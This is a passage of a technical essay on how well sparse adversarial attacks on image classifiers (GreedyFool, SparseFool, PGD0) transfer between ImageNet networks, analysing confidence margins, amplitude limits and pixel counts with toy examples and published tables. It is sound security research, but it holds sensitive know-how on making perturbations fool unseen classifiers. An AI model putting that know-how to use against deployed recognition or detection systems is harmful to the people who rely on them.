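The results for the target class "bubble" are stranger. PGD0 never made Inception-v3, the source model, output "bubble", yet VGG-16 gave that label to about one in fifteen of the same images. This is hardly transfer in the usual sense. PGD0 may have moved the images towards "bubble" far enough to change VGG-16's output but not Inception-v3's. But GreedyFool made Inception-v3 output "bubble" on 99.9% of attempts, and VGG-16 gave that label to only 0.16% of the resulting images.

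It seems more likely that VGG-16 classifies the noise itself as bubbles. PGD0 changed about 500 pixels per image, and a photograph covered in bright specks may resemble bubbles more than it resembles a vulture. If so, the label depends on the kind of noise, and the gradients of Inception-v3 may have had little effect on it. One could test this by setting 500 random pixels in each of the same photographs to extreme values and counting how often VGG-16 outputs "bubble". He and colleagues suggest instead that the transfer rate varies between classes because the two networks' decision boundaries are more alike for some classes than others, and they leave the question to later work.

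The same thing could happen in an untargeted test, where any wrong label counts. If the target network tends to label dotted photographs as bubbles or some other speckled thing, the result counts as a successful transfer even though the attacker learned nothing useful from the source network.

### Why do so few examples transfer?

The usual explanation for poor transfer is overfitting, where a model learns details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. He and colleagues argue that per-image attacks do something similar, because they rely heavily on one network's gradients for one image. The resulting pixel changes exploit peculiarities of that network that another may not share.

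The six-pixel image from earlier can show how this happens. Suppose a second linear classifier, the target, also has a gap of 40 on the unaltered image, but with different weights:

target gap = 4x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 4x₄ + 2x₅ − 2x₆ + 23

| Pixel | Largest fall in the source's gap | Largest fall in the target's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 |
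| 6 | 7 | 14 |

The smallest set of pixels that fools the source is 2 and 3, and changing them lowers its gap to −11. The same changes leave the target's gap at 7, so its label stays correct. Pixel 3 affects both classifiers equally, but pixel 2 has only a quarter of the effect on the target. If the attacker then weakens both changes by a fifth, as GreedyFool's reducing stage would, the source is still fooled and the target's gap rises to 13.6. The target is no harder to fool than the source, since changing two pixels is enough for it as well, but those are pixels 3 and 4.

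He and colleagues tested the overfitting explanation by fitting a separate generator to each photograph, instead of training one on the whole ImageNet training set as they normally do. The density was almost the same. With Inception-v3 as the source, this raised the white-box rate from 61.2% to 87.1% but lowered the transfer rate on ResNet-50 from 63.8% to 44.0%. The transfer rates on VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 also fell by more than 20 points. These results are consistent with overfitting to a single image.

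Fitting to one image can't be the whole explanation, though. All three methods fit the perturbation to one image and one source model, yet the single-image generators still fooled ResNet-50 on 44.0% of photographs, compared with 7.3% for SparseFool and 2.2% for GreedyFool at their default settings. Much of this difference must come from something besides the number of training images. The generators changed more pixels, 0.47% of the image compared with 0.26% for SparseFool and 0.11% for GreedyFool, and they also search differently.

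In his doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) suggests that dense examples transfer better because their perturbations use more of the directions that different networks share, while sparse perturbations are more specific to each network. A direction is a combination of changes to the colour values, each with its own sign and size.

In the six-pixel example, the two classifiers give each pixel a different weight, but darkening or brightening a pixel moves both gaps in the same direction. A dense attack can therefore move every pixel by 3.2 in the direction that lowers both gaps, except pixel 1, which can only fall by 1. The source's gap falls by 40.2, to just below zero, and the target's by 42.4, so both labels change. The differences between the weights largely cancel when all six pixels contribute, but with only two pixels, a difference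 at one of them is enough to keep the target's label unchanged. The example makes transfer easier than it would be between real networks, where the direction would also differ for many colour values.

Modas offers this as an interpretation and doesn't measure how many directions the networks share. A separate experiment in the thesis gives it some indirect support. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with dense adversarial examples, which makes a network harder to fool with dense perturbations. SparseFool still fooled it on every image, and Modas concludes that sparse and dense attacks exploit different features. However, the median share of pixels SparseFool had to change rose from 1.27% to 2.44%, or from about 13 pixels to 25. If the two kinds of attack had nothing in common, dense training should have had little effect on the number of pixels needed.

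Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* that most sparse attacks limit the number and size of the changes but take too little account of where they fall in the image, and that this hurts transfer. The pixels SparseFool changes gather around the heads of animals, yet they rarely fool a second network, so putting the changes on an important part of the image is not enough by itself.

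## What does a confidence margin change in the attack?

An attack that stops at the first wrong label leaves little room for differences between the source and the target. With a confidence margin κ above zero, the attacker pushes the image further past the source's boundary. The margin enters the attack through the loss:

loss(x) = max( z_y(x) − max z_i(x), −κ ), with the inner maximum taken over every class i other than y

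The logit gap is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. While the gap is above −κ, where κ is the confidence margin, the loss equals the gap, and descending its gradient lowers the true class's logit relative to that of the highest-scoring other class. Once the gap reaches −κ, the loss stays at −κ and its gradient is zero, so lowering the gap further does not reduce the loss.

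The altered Chihuahua photograph from earlier has a gap of −0.8, so with κ = 0 the attack stops. With κ = 6 it continues until some wrong class leads by 6, for instance with logits of 10.1 for "Chihuahua" and 16.1 for "French bulldog". The network then gives "French bulldog" about 400 times the probability of "Chihuahua", since *e*⁶ is about 403.

A targeted attack replaces the true class with the target class t and reverses the sign:

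loss(x) = max( max z_i(x) − z_t(x), −κ ), with the inner maximum taken over every class i other than t

In a targeted attack, the target class must lead every other class by κ. If the logit for "vulture" in the example is 3.0, an untargeted attack with κ = 6 has finished, but an attack targeting "vulture" still has a loss of 13.1.

### Where the margin comes from

Carlini and Wagner introduced κ in a 2016 paper, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. Their dense attack minimises the squared Euclidean distance from the original image plus a constant times the targeted loss. Once the gap is below −κ, the search only reduces the distance, which moves the image back towards the original. The finished example therefore has a gap close to −κ and is about as near to the original as that gap allows.

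They chose logits over probabilities after comparing seven loss functions on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit version succeeded on every image, while the same difference computed from softmax probabilities succeeded on 44%. The target class's logit rises almost linearly as the image moves from the original to the adversarial version. Its probability barely changes at first and then climbs steeply, so the attack has almost no gradient at the start. If the logit keeps rising linearly past the boundary, each extra unit of κ should require about the same additional distance, although they measured it only as far as the adversarial image.

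Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero in most of their tests. They raised it to attack defensive distillation, a 2016 defence that trains one network, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape. During training, the defender divides the logits by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax. After training, the defender skips this division, which makes the second network extremely confident. Its gradients often round to zero, and earlier attacks that relied on gradients had succeeded only 0.5% of the time.

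Carlini and Wagner's attacks fooled distilled networks directly, but they also wanted to show that an attacker could do without the distilled network's gradients. They built examples on an ordinary MNIST network and raised the confidence margin, κ, from 0 to 40. When they trained two ordinary networks on half of the data each, the transfer rate from one to the other rose linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. Transfer to a distilled network reached 100% only at κ = 40.

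Later tests with dense attacks found limits to this benefit. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the experiment on MNIST with a different optimiser. Transfer to a distilled network rose to nearly 98% for randomly chosen target classes, then fell when κ exceeded 50, because the attack had difficulty reaching such a margin even on the undefended source. On ImageNet, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that a larger κ made Carlini and Wagner's attack transfer only slightly better and fail more often on the source model. Near-perfect transfer between digit classifiers therefore does not reliably predict a margin's effect on photographs. None of these tests limited the number of changed pixels.

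### Why GreedyFool drops its reducing stage

Dong and colleagues include the margin κ in their sparse attack, GreedyFool, through its untargeted loss. When κ is above 0, the increasing stage keeps adding pixels after the label has flipped, until a wrong class leads by more than κ. They then skip the reducing stage, because it checks only whether the label is still wrong and would remove pixels needed for the margin.

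In the six-pixel image, the reducing stage would undo the effect of the margin. With κ = 0, the greedy attacker stops at a gap of −16, after changing pixels 1, 2 and 3. With κ = 20, the attacker must also change pixel 4, and the gap falls to −26. The reducing stage would then restore pixel 1, then pixel 4, and weaken the changes to pixels 2 and 3 until the gap is barely negative, which gives the same image as with κ = 0.

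In this example, keeping the lost margin would also have made the attack transfer. On the second classifier from the earlier example, the four changes lower the gap from 40 to −17, which fools the classifier. Changing only pixels 2 and 3, even at full strength, leaves the gap at 7, so the classifier isn't fooled.

The conflict comes from the test that the reducing stage applies. An attacker could instead require the gap to stay at or below −κ after each removal. For κ = 20, this version would still remove pixel 1, since the other three changes bring the source's gap to −21, and it would keep pixel 4. The three remaining changes would still fool the target. Dong and colleagues omit the stage, which is simpler, and He and colleagues follow them. This matters when comparing default GreedyFool with a wide-margin version, because the two differ both in margin and in whether they remove unnecessary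 pixels.

*TREND* (2020) attributes DeepFool's poor transfer to low-confidence examples tailored to one network. It advises against raising the confidence, though, because DeepFool is designed to find small perturbations. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the same study found that raising κ from 0 to 30 improved transfer but increased both the Euclidean size of the perturbation and the largest change to any one pixel value.

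### Why a margin might help transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of attack in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. A maximum-confidence attack limits the size of the change and makes the model as wrong as possible within that limit. PGD0 is a maximum-confidence attack because it has a fixed pixel budget. GreedyFool with a margin falls between the two, since it fixes the confidence and tries to keep the number of changed pixels low.

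They state that high-confidence examples have a better chance of transferring, but they take this from earlier work and use maximum-confidence attacks throughout. Their own contribution is an account of how much a change built on one model affects another. Near the original image, they treat each model's loss as linear. If the attacker moves the image a Euclidean distance d along the source's gradient, then

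rise in the target's loss ≈ d × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine measures gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and negative when a change that hurts the source helps the target.

The same algebra applies to the logit gap. To fool the target, the attacker must lower the target's gap by at least its starting value. The gap falls further when the perturbation is larger, the target responds more steeply, or the gradients are better aligned. A larger confidence margin increases the perturbation's size but doesn't make the two networks more alike, so when alignment is poor, most of the added perturbation affects only the source.

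In the six-pixel example, the cosine between the two classifiers' weights is 0.85. If the attacker could move every pixel freely along the source's gradient, the target's gap would fall by 0.80 for each unit that the source's gap fell. Changing only pixels 2 and 3 by their full amounts lowers the source's gap by 51 and the target's by 33, or 0.65 for each unit. How well a sparse attack transfers depends on how well the gradients agree at the pixels it changes, so their alignment over the whole image can be misleading.

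Demontis and colleagues tested alignment on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines, including support-vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. Better-aligned pairs produced more similar perturbations. Alignment also correlated with the target's error on transferred examples relative to its error under direct attack. An experiment on Android malware confirmed the main findings. It resembles a sparse attack more closely because the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to each program.

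Applying this to ImageNet is a large extrapolation. The linear approximation is most reliable for small changes, but a sparse attack may move a colour value across the whole scale. As the image moves away from the original, both gradients change and may no longer align. A wider margin can even reduce transfer. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) tested networks that detect manipulated images and found that raising the margin improved transfer in most cases, but reduced it for one pair of networks trained to detect resizing.

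### A toy case

In an invented example, a source model has a logit gap of 3 on a photograph. Each pixel the attack changes lowers that gap by 0.10, but lowers a target model's gap by only 0.02. If the attack stops once the source model's gap reaches −κ, it changes (3 + κ)/0.10 pixels.

| κ | Changed pixels | Source's final gap | Fall in the target's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 60 | −3 | 1.2 |
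| 6 | 90 | −6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 150 | −12 | 3.0 |

At κ = 0, the attack fools targets whose gap on the original photograph was below 0.6. Raising κ to 6 extends this to gaps below 1.8 and triples the number of pixels changed. A target as confident as the source, with a gap of 3, still classifies the image correctly until κ exceeds 12.

An attacker could change fewer pixels by using a source model better aligned with the target. If each pixel lowered the target's gap by 0.05 instead of 0.02, the original 30 pixels would lower it by 1.5. With the poorly aligned source, the attacker needs κ = 4.5 and 75 pixels for the same effect.

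The margin and the number of changed pixels rise together here, so we can't tell from the table which of them fools the target. An attacker who ignored κ and changed 90 such pixels would get the same result.

Real attacks are less regular. A greedy search tends to find the most effective pixels early, so later ones may add less to the margin, and each further unit of κ may require more pixels. But GreedyFool also keeps adjusting the pixels it has already selected, so part of the margin can come from stronger changes to those pixels, until they reach the amplitude limit.

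### The same κ can mean different things

A network's logits have no natural unit. If someone doubles every logit, the order of the classes stays the same, and so does every label. The probabilities do change, and a class that was 12 times as probable as its rival becomes about 150 times as probable. The logit gap doubles too, so any given κ requires only half as much of the attack. More generally, if a multiplies all the logits, the condition

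a × gap ≤ −κ is the same as gap ≤ −κ/a

In the toy case, the doubled source starts with a gap of 6, and each changed pixel lowers it by 0.20. With κ = 0, the attack still changes 30 pixels. With κ = 6, it stops after 60 pixels instead of 90, so the target's gap falls by 1.2 instead of 1.8. The same κ therefore produces a less transferable example, even though the doubled source gives every image the same label as before.

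Defensive distillation can make a network's logits much larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average in a network distilled at a temperature of 100, compared with 5.8 without distillation. If the gaps between logits grew by the same factor, about 83, a margin of 40 on the distilled network would be equivalent to about 0.5 on the ordinary one.

In their transfer test, however, the distilled network was the target, and κ applied to the ordinary source network. Multiplying a target's logits doesn't move its decision boundary, so larger logits alone can't explain why the distilled network required κ = 40. Distillation must also have moved the boundary.

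A value of κ can therefore be interpreted only if the source model is known. When the amplitude was unlimited, He and colleagues used κ = 15 on both Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, but the attacks may not have gone equally far past the two models' decision boundaries. Their comparison doesn't depend on this, because they chose κ to match the pixel counts of other attacks. Reporting κ as a multiple of the source's typical logit gap on unaltered photographs would make sources easier to compare. In the toy case, κ = 6 is twice the original source's gap, and the source with doubled logits would need κ = 12 for the same attack. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) question the use of logits altogether, because they found that the gap between softmax probabilities was a better guide to transfer against commercial image services.

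## How much transfer does a wider margin buy, and at what cost in pixels?

In the supplement to their 2020 paper, Dong and colleagues raised GreedyFool's confidence margin κ from 0 to 6 in steps of one. They built examples on each of DenseNet-161, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with no effective amplitude limit (ε = 255), and tested each set on the other two networks. They used only the increasing stage, so only the margin differs between the columns.

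| Source | Measure | κ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | mean changed pixels | 47.79 | 59.06 | 72.37 | 85.37 | 99.57 | 113.43 | 127.48 |
| | transfer to ResNet-50 (%) | 17.00 | 18.00 | 23.33 | 24.67 | 27.67 | 30.33 | 32.33 |
| | transfer to VGG-16 (%) | 23.33 | 29.00 | 29.67 | 35.67 | 40.00 | 45.00 | 48.00 |
| ResNet-50 | mean changed pixels | 36.41 | 47.40 | 58.48 | 71.41 | 84.20 | 94.27 | 109.30 |
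| | transfer to DenseNet-161 (%) | 9.67 | 13.00 | 16.00 | 17.33 | 21.67 | 21.33 | 23.67 |
| | transfer to VGG-16 (%) | 21.00 | 26.33 | 32.00 | 36.00 | 40.67 | 44.00 | 44.67 |
| VGG-16 | mean changed pixels | 24.42 | 33.61 | 41.76 | 49.85 | 60.17 | 68.77 | 77.62 |
| | transfer to DenseNet-161 (%) | 7.00 | 12.67 | 14.00 | 15.67 | 16.00 | 17.33 | 20.00 |
| | transfer to ResNet-50 (%) | 9.00 | 12.67 | 16.33 | 17.00 | 17.67 | 19.33 | 21.00 |

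With DenseNet-161 as the source, raising κ from 0 to 6 multiplies the number of changed pixels by 2.7. Transfer to ResNet-50 nearly doubles, from 17.00% to 32.33%, and transfer to VGG-16 slightly more than doubles, from 23.33% to 48.00%. The perturbation still changes only about 0.25% of the pixels in a 224×224 image.

Each additional unit of κ requires 11 to 14 more pixels on DenseNet-161, 10 to 15 on ResNet-50 and 8 to 10 on VGG-16. These increments are steady enough that the straight line from the toy case is a fair approximation over this range. A typical photograph needs a little less than the mean increase suggests. On DenseNet-161, the median rises by 65 pixels, from 32 to 97, while the mean rises by 80.

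### How much can 300 photographs show?

Dong and colleagues don't say how many photographs they used in this test. All the transfer rates in the sweep are multiples of a third of a percent, which fits 300 photographs. With 600, about half of the rates would end in .17, .50 or .83, and none does. They can't have used 5,000, as they did in their main ImageNet tests on Inception-v3, because every rate would then be a multiple of 0.02%, and 23.33% and 29.67% are not.

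With a sample of 300, each rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points. The table shows these errors and the gain in transfer per extra pixel.

| Source | Target | Transfer at κ = 0 (%) | Transfer at κ = 6 (%) | Gain (points) | Points per extra pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50 | 17.0 ± 2.2 | 32.3 ± 2.7 | 15.3 | 0.19 |
| DenseNet-161 | VGG-16 | 23.3 ± 2.4 | 48.0 ± 2.9 | 24.7 | 0.31 |
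| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | 9.7 ± 1.7 | 23.7 ± 2.5 | 14.0 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 21.0 ± 2.4 | 44.7 ± 2.9 | 23.7 | 0.32 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 20.0 ± 2.3 | 13.0 | 0.24 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 9.0 ± 1.7 | 21.0 ± 2.4 | 12.0 | 0.23 |

The gains from κ = 0 to κ = 6 are too large to be sampling noise. Every gain would be more than four times its standard error even if the two rates came from separate samples of photographs. An extra pixel adds the most transfer when VGG-16 is the target, which is also the network that random dots disturbed most in the SparseFool control.

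Many single steps in κ change the number of successful transfers by only a few photographs, and one step lowers it. Examples made on ResNet-50 fool DenseNet-161 on one fewer photograph at κ = 5 than at κ = 4. Suppose a step gains five photographs and loses none. If the extra margin made no difference, each of the five changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and all five would go the same way one time in sixteen (6.25%). A gain of at most five photographs (1.67 percentage points) is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, even if the step loses none.

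Fourteen of the 36 steps are that small. They include the step from κ = 1 to κ = 2 between DenseNet-161 and VGG-16 (two photographs), all four steps above κ = 2 between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the four steps between κ = 1 and κ = 5 from VGG-16 to DenseNet-161.

The best case may be close to the truth. GreedyFool's loss has the same gradient for every κ until the gap reaches −κ, so a run with a wider margin should follow the same path as a run with a narrower one and stop later. Most photographs that fool the target at one κ will probably still fool it at the next. But the attack keeps adjusting pixels it has already changed, and some photographs may return to their correct label. If the samples were entirely separate, only the first of the steps for transfer from VGG-16 to DenseNet-161, out of 36 steps in all, would exceed twice its standard error. An attacker can't tell from the sweep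 whether κ = 4 or κ = 5 is the better choice.

Widening the margin may bring diminishing returns when VGG-16 is the source. The first half of the sweep gains 26 and 24 photographs on the two targets, while the second half gains only 13 and 12 for about the same number of extra pixels. This slowdown is about twice its standard error on each target, so it may not hold up in a larger test. With DenseNet-161 as the source, the two halves gain equally, with 23 photographs each on ResNet-50 and 37 each on VGG-16.

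### Wider margins, with and without an amplitude limit

He et al. used much larger margins to match their generator's pixel counts. They tried only one raised value of κ in each setting, so each setting has results for only two margins. Each arrow in the table goes from the default attack to the wide-margin attack.

| ε | Source | κ | Density (%) | Transfer to the other source model (%) | Transfer to VGG-16 (%) | Transfer to DenseNet-161 (%) |
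|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | Inception-v3 | 0 → 15 | 0.11 → 0.67 | 2.16 → 15.09 | 5.38 → 26.37 | 1.38 → 11.94 |
| 255 | ResNet-50 | 0 → 15 | 0.22 → 0.75 | 2.52 → 29.12 | 8.88 → 43.88 | 1.80 → 30.09 |
| 10 | Inception-v3 | 0 → 40 | 0.55 → 18.19 | 0.94 → 10.67 | 0.58 → 11.24 | 2.08 → 6.67 |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 0 → 30 | 0.59 → 12.64 | 3.20 → 12.35 | 2.76 → 17.09 | 1.42 → 20.89 |

The reducing stage would have removed some of the extra pixels, but in Dong and colleagues' experiments it removed only 9% to 20% of the pixels, which is small compared with the differences here.

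With no effective amplitude limit, a wide margin is a good bargain. Examples built on Inception-v3 go from about 100 changed pixels to 600, and their transfer to ResNet-50 rises sevenfold. At ε = 10, the same pair of networks needs nearly 16,000 extra pixels for a smaller gain, and the attack ends up changing more than one pixel in six. Dividing the extra pixels by the points gained gives the price of one percentage point of transfer:

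| Source | Target | Extra pixels per point, ε = 255 | Extra pixels per point, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 39 | 1,620 |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 24 | 1,480 |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-161 | 47 | 3,440 |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 10 | 660 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 8 | 420 |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | 9 | 310 |

The limit multiplies the number of pixels changed by a factor of 33 to 73. The results at ε = 10 have been replicated reasonably well. In 2026, Song and Jung repeated the attack from ResNet-50 with κ = 30, at almost the same density, and fooled DenseNet-161 on 19.83% of the photographs it had classified correctly.

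He and colleagues describe a sample of 5,000 photographs, but they may have used fewer for the wide-margin rows, perhaps because those settings are slower. Any rate measured on 5,000 photographs is a multiple of 0.02%. All the default rates are, but each wide-margin row contains at least one rate that isn't, such as 15.09% or 30.09%. Even with 500 photographs, the standard error on 15.09% would be only 1.6 points, too small to explain the gains.

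### Why the amplitude limit sets the price

To a first approximation, changing a colour value lowers the logit gap by the size of its gradient times the size of the change. An amplitude limit caps each change, so the attacker has to change more pixels to lower the gap by the same amount, and the later ones have weaker gradients.

In the six-pixel image, changing pixels 2 and 3 without a limit takes the gap from 40 to −11, so a margin of 6 requires no more pixels than flipping the label. If no pixel may move by more than 4, changing the same two pixels lowers the gap by only 28. The attacker then has to change four pixels to flip the label and all six to reach a margin of 6, and cannot reach a margin of 10.

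Real networks behave much the same way when the limit is tight. Dong and colleagues needed a median of 222.5 pixels to fool Inception-v3 at ε = 10, 472 at ε = 5 and 1,121 at ε = 2.5, so each halving of the limit slightly more than doubled the count. When the limit is loose, it matters far less, partly because few colour values can change by the full 255 levels anyway.

The distance each colour value can move roughly predicts how many extra pixels a wider margin requires. A value at a random point on the scale can move about 127 levels in the direction the attacker wants, nearly 13 times as far as ε = 10 allows. In the results of He and colleagues, each unit of κ requires about 33 extra pixels on Inception-v3 at ε = 255 and 394 at ε = 10, a ratio of 12. On ResNet-50 the figures are 18 and 202, a ratio of 11. The close agreement is partly luck, since neither the networks nor the attack is linear.

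This accounts for a factor of about 12, but the number of pixels needed for a given gain in transfer rises by a factor of at least 33. The rest of the increase arises because each unit of κ adds only between a third and a sixth as much transfer at ε = 10 as at ε = 255. One possible reason is that a few hundred high-contrast dots disturb almost any network a little, whatever the source, while changes of ten levels depend on the source's gradients. Another is that the last units of a margin of 30 or 40 each add less transfer than the first 15 do. Testing intermediate values of κ at ε = 10, together with a control using random changes of ten levels, would help to separate these explanations.

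### Running time

A wide margin also takes longer to reach. These are the average times that He and colleagues report:

| ε | Source | Default GreedyFool (seconds per image) | Wide margin (seconds per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | Inception-v3 | 7.05 | 63.12 |
| 255 | ResNet-50 | 6.74 | 22.87 |
| 10 | Inception-v3 | 2.79 | 84.67 |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 1.22 | 20.49 |

At ε = 255, GreedyFool adds one pixel per round, so changing 600 pixels takes about 600 rounds. Attacking 5,000 photographs one after another on Inception-v3 would take about 10 hours with the default attack and 88 hours with κ = 15. With κ = 40 at ε = 10, it would take nearly five days.

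### The overshoot factor makes a similar trade

He and colleagues also raised SparseFool's overshoot factor λ, to 10 in most settings and to 15 for ResNet-50 at ε = 10.

| ε | Source | Density (%) | Seconds per image | Transfer to the other source model (%) | Transfer to VGG-16 (%) | Transfer to DenseNet-161 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | Inception-v3 | 0.26 → 0.52 | 13.80 → 8.80 | 7.34 → 11.76 | 14.24 → 24.50 | 5.04 → 6.96 |
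| 255 | ResNet-50 | 0.41 → 0.66 | 14.23 → 5.81 | 21.56 → 27.18 | 25.34 → 35.40 | 9.90 → 13.56 |
| 10 | Inception-v3 | 1.65 → 12.56 | 29.60 → 83.85 | 4.94 → 7.99 | 9.10 → 12.63 | 4.08 → 11.40 |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 1.27 → 9.72 | 7.80 → 36.00 | 2.92 → 11.87 | 2.94 → 13.39 | 2.02 → 14.23 |

Transfer rises in every case, but with the amplitude limit, the gain again requires changing far more pixels. On Inception-v3 at ε = 255, transfer to VGG-16 rises by 10 points when the density doubles. At ε = 10, it rises by less than 4 points, even though the density increases more than sevenfold.

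A larger overshoot factor can save time, unlike a wider margin. At ε = 255, it made the attack faster on both sources, which fits Modas and colleagues' finding that larger values of λ need fewer rounds. At ε = 10, it made the attack three to five times slower. SparseFool changes one colour value at a time, and when each can move by only ten levels, it has to change thousands of them before the image reaches the plane.

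### Two results for default GreedyFool

The two groups agree that a wider margin helps, but they disagree about where it starts from. Both built examples on ResNet-50 at ε = 255, with SparseFool and with GreedyFool at κ = 0:

| Attack | Study | Mean changed pixels | Transfer to DenseNet-161 (%) | Transfer to VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | Dong and colleagues | 152 | 9.67 | 21.33 |
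| SparseFool | He and colleagues | about 206 | 9.90 | 25.34 |
| GreedyFool | Dong and colleagues | 36 | 9.67 | 21.00 |
| GreedyFool | He and colleagues | about 110 | 1.80 | 8.88 |

For GreedyFool, He and colleagues report three times as many changed pixels and less than a fifth of the transfer to DenseNet-161. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so the small sample in the supplement can't explain it. It also changes the ranking of the attacks. In one study, SparseFool transfers far better than default GreedyFool. In the other, the two transfer about equally well, and GreedyFool changes a quarter as many pixels.

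The photographs could be responsible, because those that He and colleagues used, which their networks mostly classify correctly, are probably harder to attack. On Inception-v3 at ε = 255, both default attacks changed about 1.6 times as many pixels in He and colleagues' tests as in Dong and colleagues' tests.

The supplement doesn't define its success rate, which may include photographs that the target mislabelled before the attack. If so, it overstates transfer by a similar number of points at every κ. Correcting for this would leave the 14-point gain in transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-161 about the same, but the relative increase would be larger because the starting rate would be lower.

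But a difference in the photographs or the denominator should affect SparseFool too, and the SparseFool rates match closely. Harder photographs might have lowered SparseFool's transfer while its extra pixels raised it by about the same amount, but that would be a coincidence. More likely, the GreedyFool rates differ because the groups ran the attack differently.

One known difference between the default and wide-margin runs is the reducing stage, which He and colleagues appear to have left on for the default runs. This stage removes pixels, which could hurt transfer if some of them mattered more to the target model than to the source. The default and wide-margin rows may also come from different scripts, because Dong and colleagues published separate ones for white-box and black-box attacks, and the confidence setting has no effect in the white-box script.

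The reducing stage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. It removes pixels, yet the examples from the study that kept it have more of them. There is also little margin for it to remove, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label is usually close to the boundary already. In the supplement's sweep on ResNet-50, the first unit of κ took 11 pixels, so removing one pixel lowers the margin by about 0.09.

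The two groups' results still disagree when both leave the stage out. He and colleagues changed about 376 pixels with κ = 15 and fooled VGG-16 on 43.88% of photographs, while Dong and colleagues changed 109 pixels with κ = 6 and reached 44.67%.

The distortion map is another possible explanation, because the supplement doesn't state whether the sweep used it. At ε = 255 on Inception-v3, Dong and colleagues found that the map raised the mean number of changed pixels from 53 to 62. That increase is much smaller than a threefold difference, although moving the changes into textured areas might also weaken their effect on a second network. Other settings, such as the number of pixels added per round, may also have differed. Running GreedyFool at κ = 0 on the same set of photographs, with and without the reducing stage and the map, would show how much each contributes.

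## Is it the margin or the extra pixels that makes the examples transfer?

In all the tests of GreedyFool so far, a wider confidence margin came with more changed pixels, so either could explain the higher transfer rates. None of the groups varied the margin while holding the number of pixels fixed. Their results do show that the number of pixels is not enough by itself to explain transfer, and that an attack can transfer about as well as wide-margin GreedyFool without κ in its loss.

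There is also a third candidate, the choice of pixels. In the six-pixel example, an attacker who changes three pixels as far as they will go can get quite different results:

| Changed pixels | Source's final gap | Target's final gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | −16 | 3 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −21 | −13 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | −5 | −23 |

Swapping pixel 1 for pixel 4 widens the margin on the source and also fools the target. But the last set of pixels has the narrowest margin and the largest effect on the target, because pixels 4 and 5 affect the target twice as much as they affect the source. Comparing examples with equal pixel counts is therefore a fair test of the margin only if the pixels are equally well chosen for the target.

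### Equal pixel counts in the GreedyFool sweep

The sweep of κ by Dong and colleagues allows a rough test, because some source models take fewer pixels to fool than others. GreedyFool needs 24 pixels on average to fool VGG-16 and 48 to fool DenseNet-161. With 50 pixels changed, its VGG-16 examples reach a margin of 3. If the margin itself helps, these examples should transfer better than DenseNet-161 examples that have nearly the same number of changed pixels but no margin.

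Dong and colleagues did not make this comparison. The table below is a new calculation from their results. It includes every pair of entries with the same target, different margins, and mean pixel counts that differ by at most three.

| Target | Narrower margin | Wider margin | Transfer, narrower (%) | Transfer, wider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161, κ = 0, 47.79 pixels | VGG-16, κ = 3, 49.85 pixels | 17.00 | 17.00 |
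| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161, κ = 1, 59.06 pixels | VGG-16, κ = 4, 60.17 pixels | 18.00 | 17.67 |
| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50, κ = 0, 36.41 pixels | VGG-16, κ = 1, 33.61 pixels | 9.67 | 12.67 |
| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50, κ = 1, 47.40 pixels | VGG-16, κ = 3, 49.85 pixels | 13.00 | 15.67 |
| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50, κ = 2, 58.48 pixels | VGG-16, κ = 4, 60.17 pixels | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50, κ = 3, 71.41 pixels | VGG-16, κ = 5, 68.77 pixels | 17.33 | 17.33 |
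| VGG-16 | DenseNet-161, κ = 0, 47.79 pixels | ResNet-50, κ = 1, 47.40 pixels | 23.33 | 26.33 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-161, κ = 1, 59.06 pixels | ResNet-50, κ = 2, 58.48 pixels | 29.00 | 32.00 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-161, κ = 2, 72.37 pixels | ResNet-50, κ = 3, 71.41 pixels | 29.67 | 36.00 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-161, κ = 3, 85.37 pixels | ResNet-50, κ = 4, 84.20 pixels | 35.67 | 40.67 |

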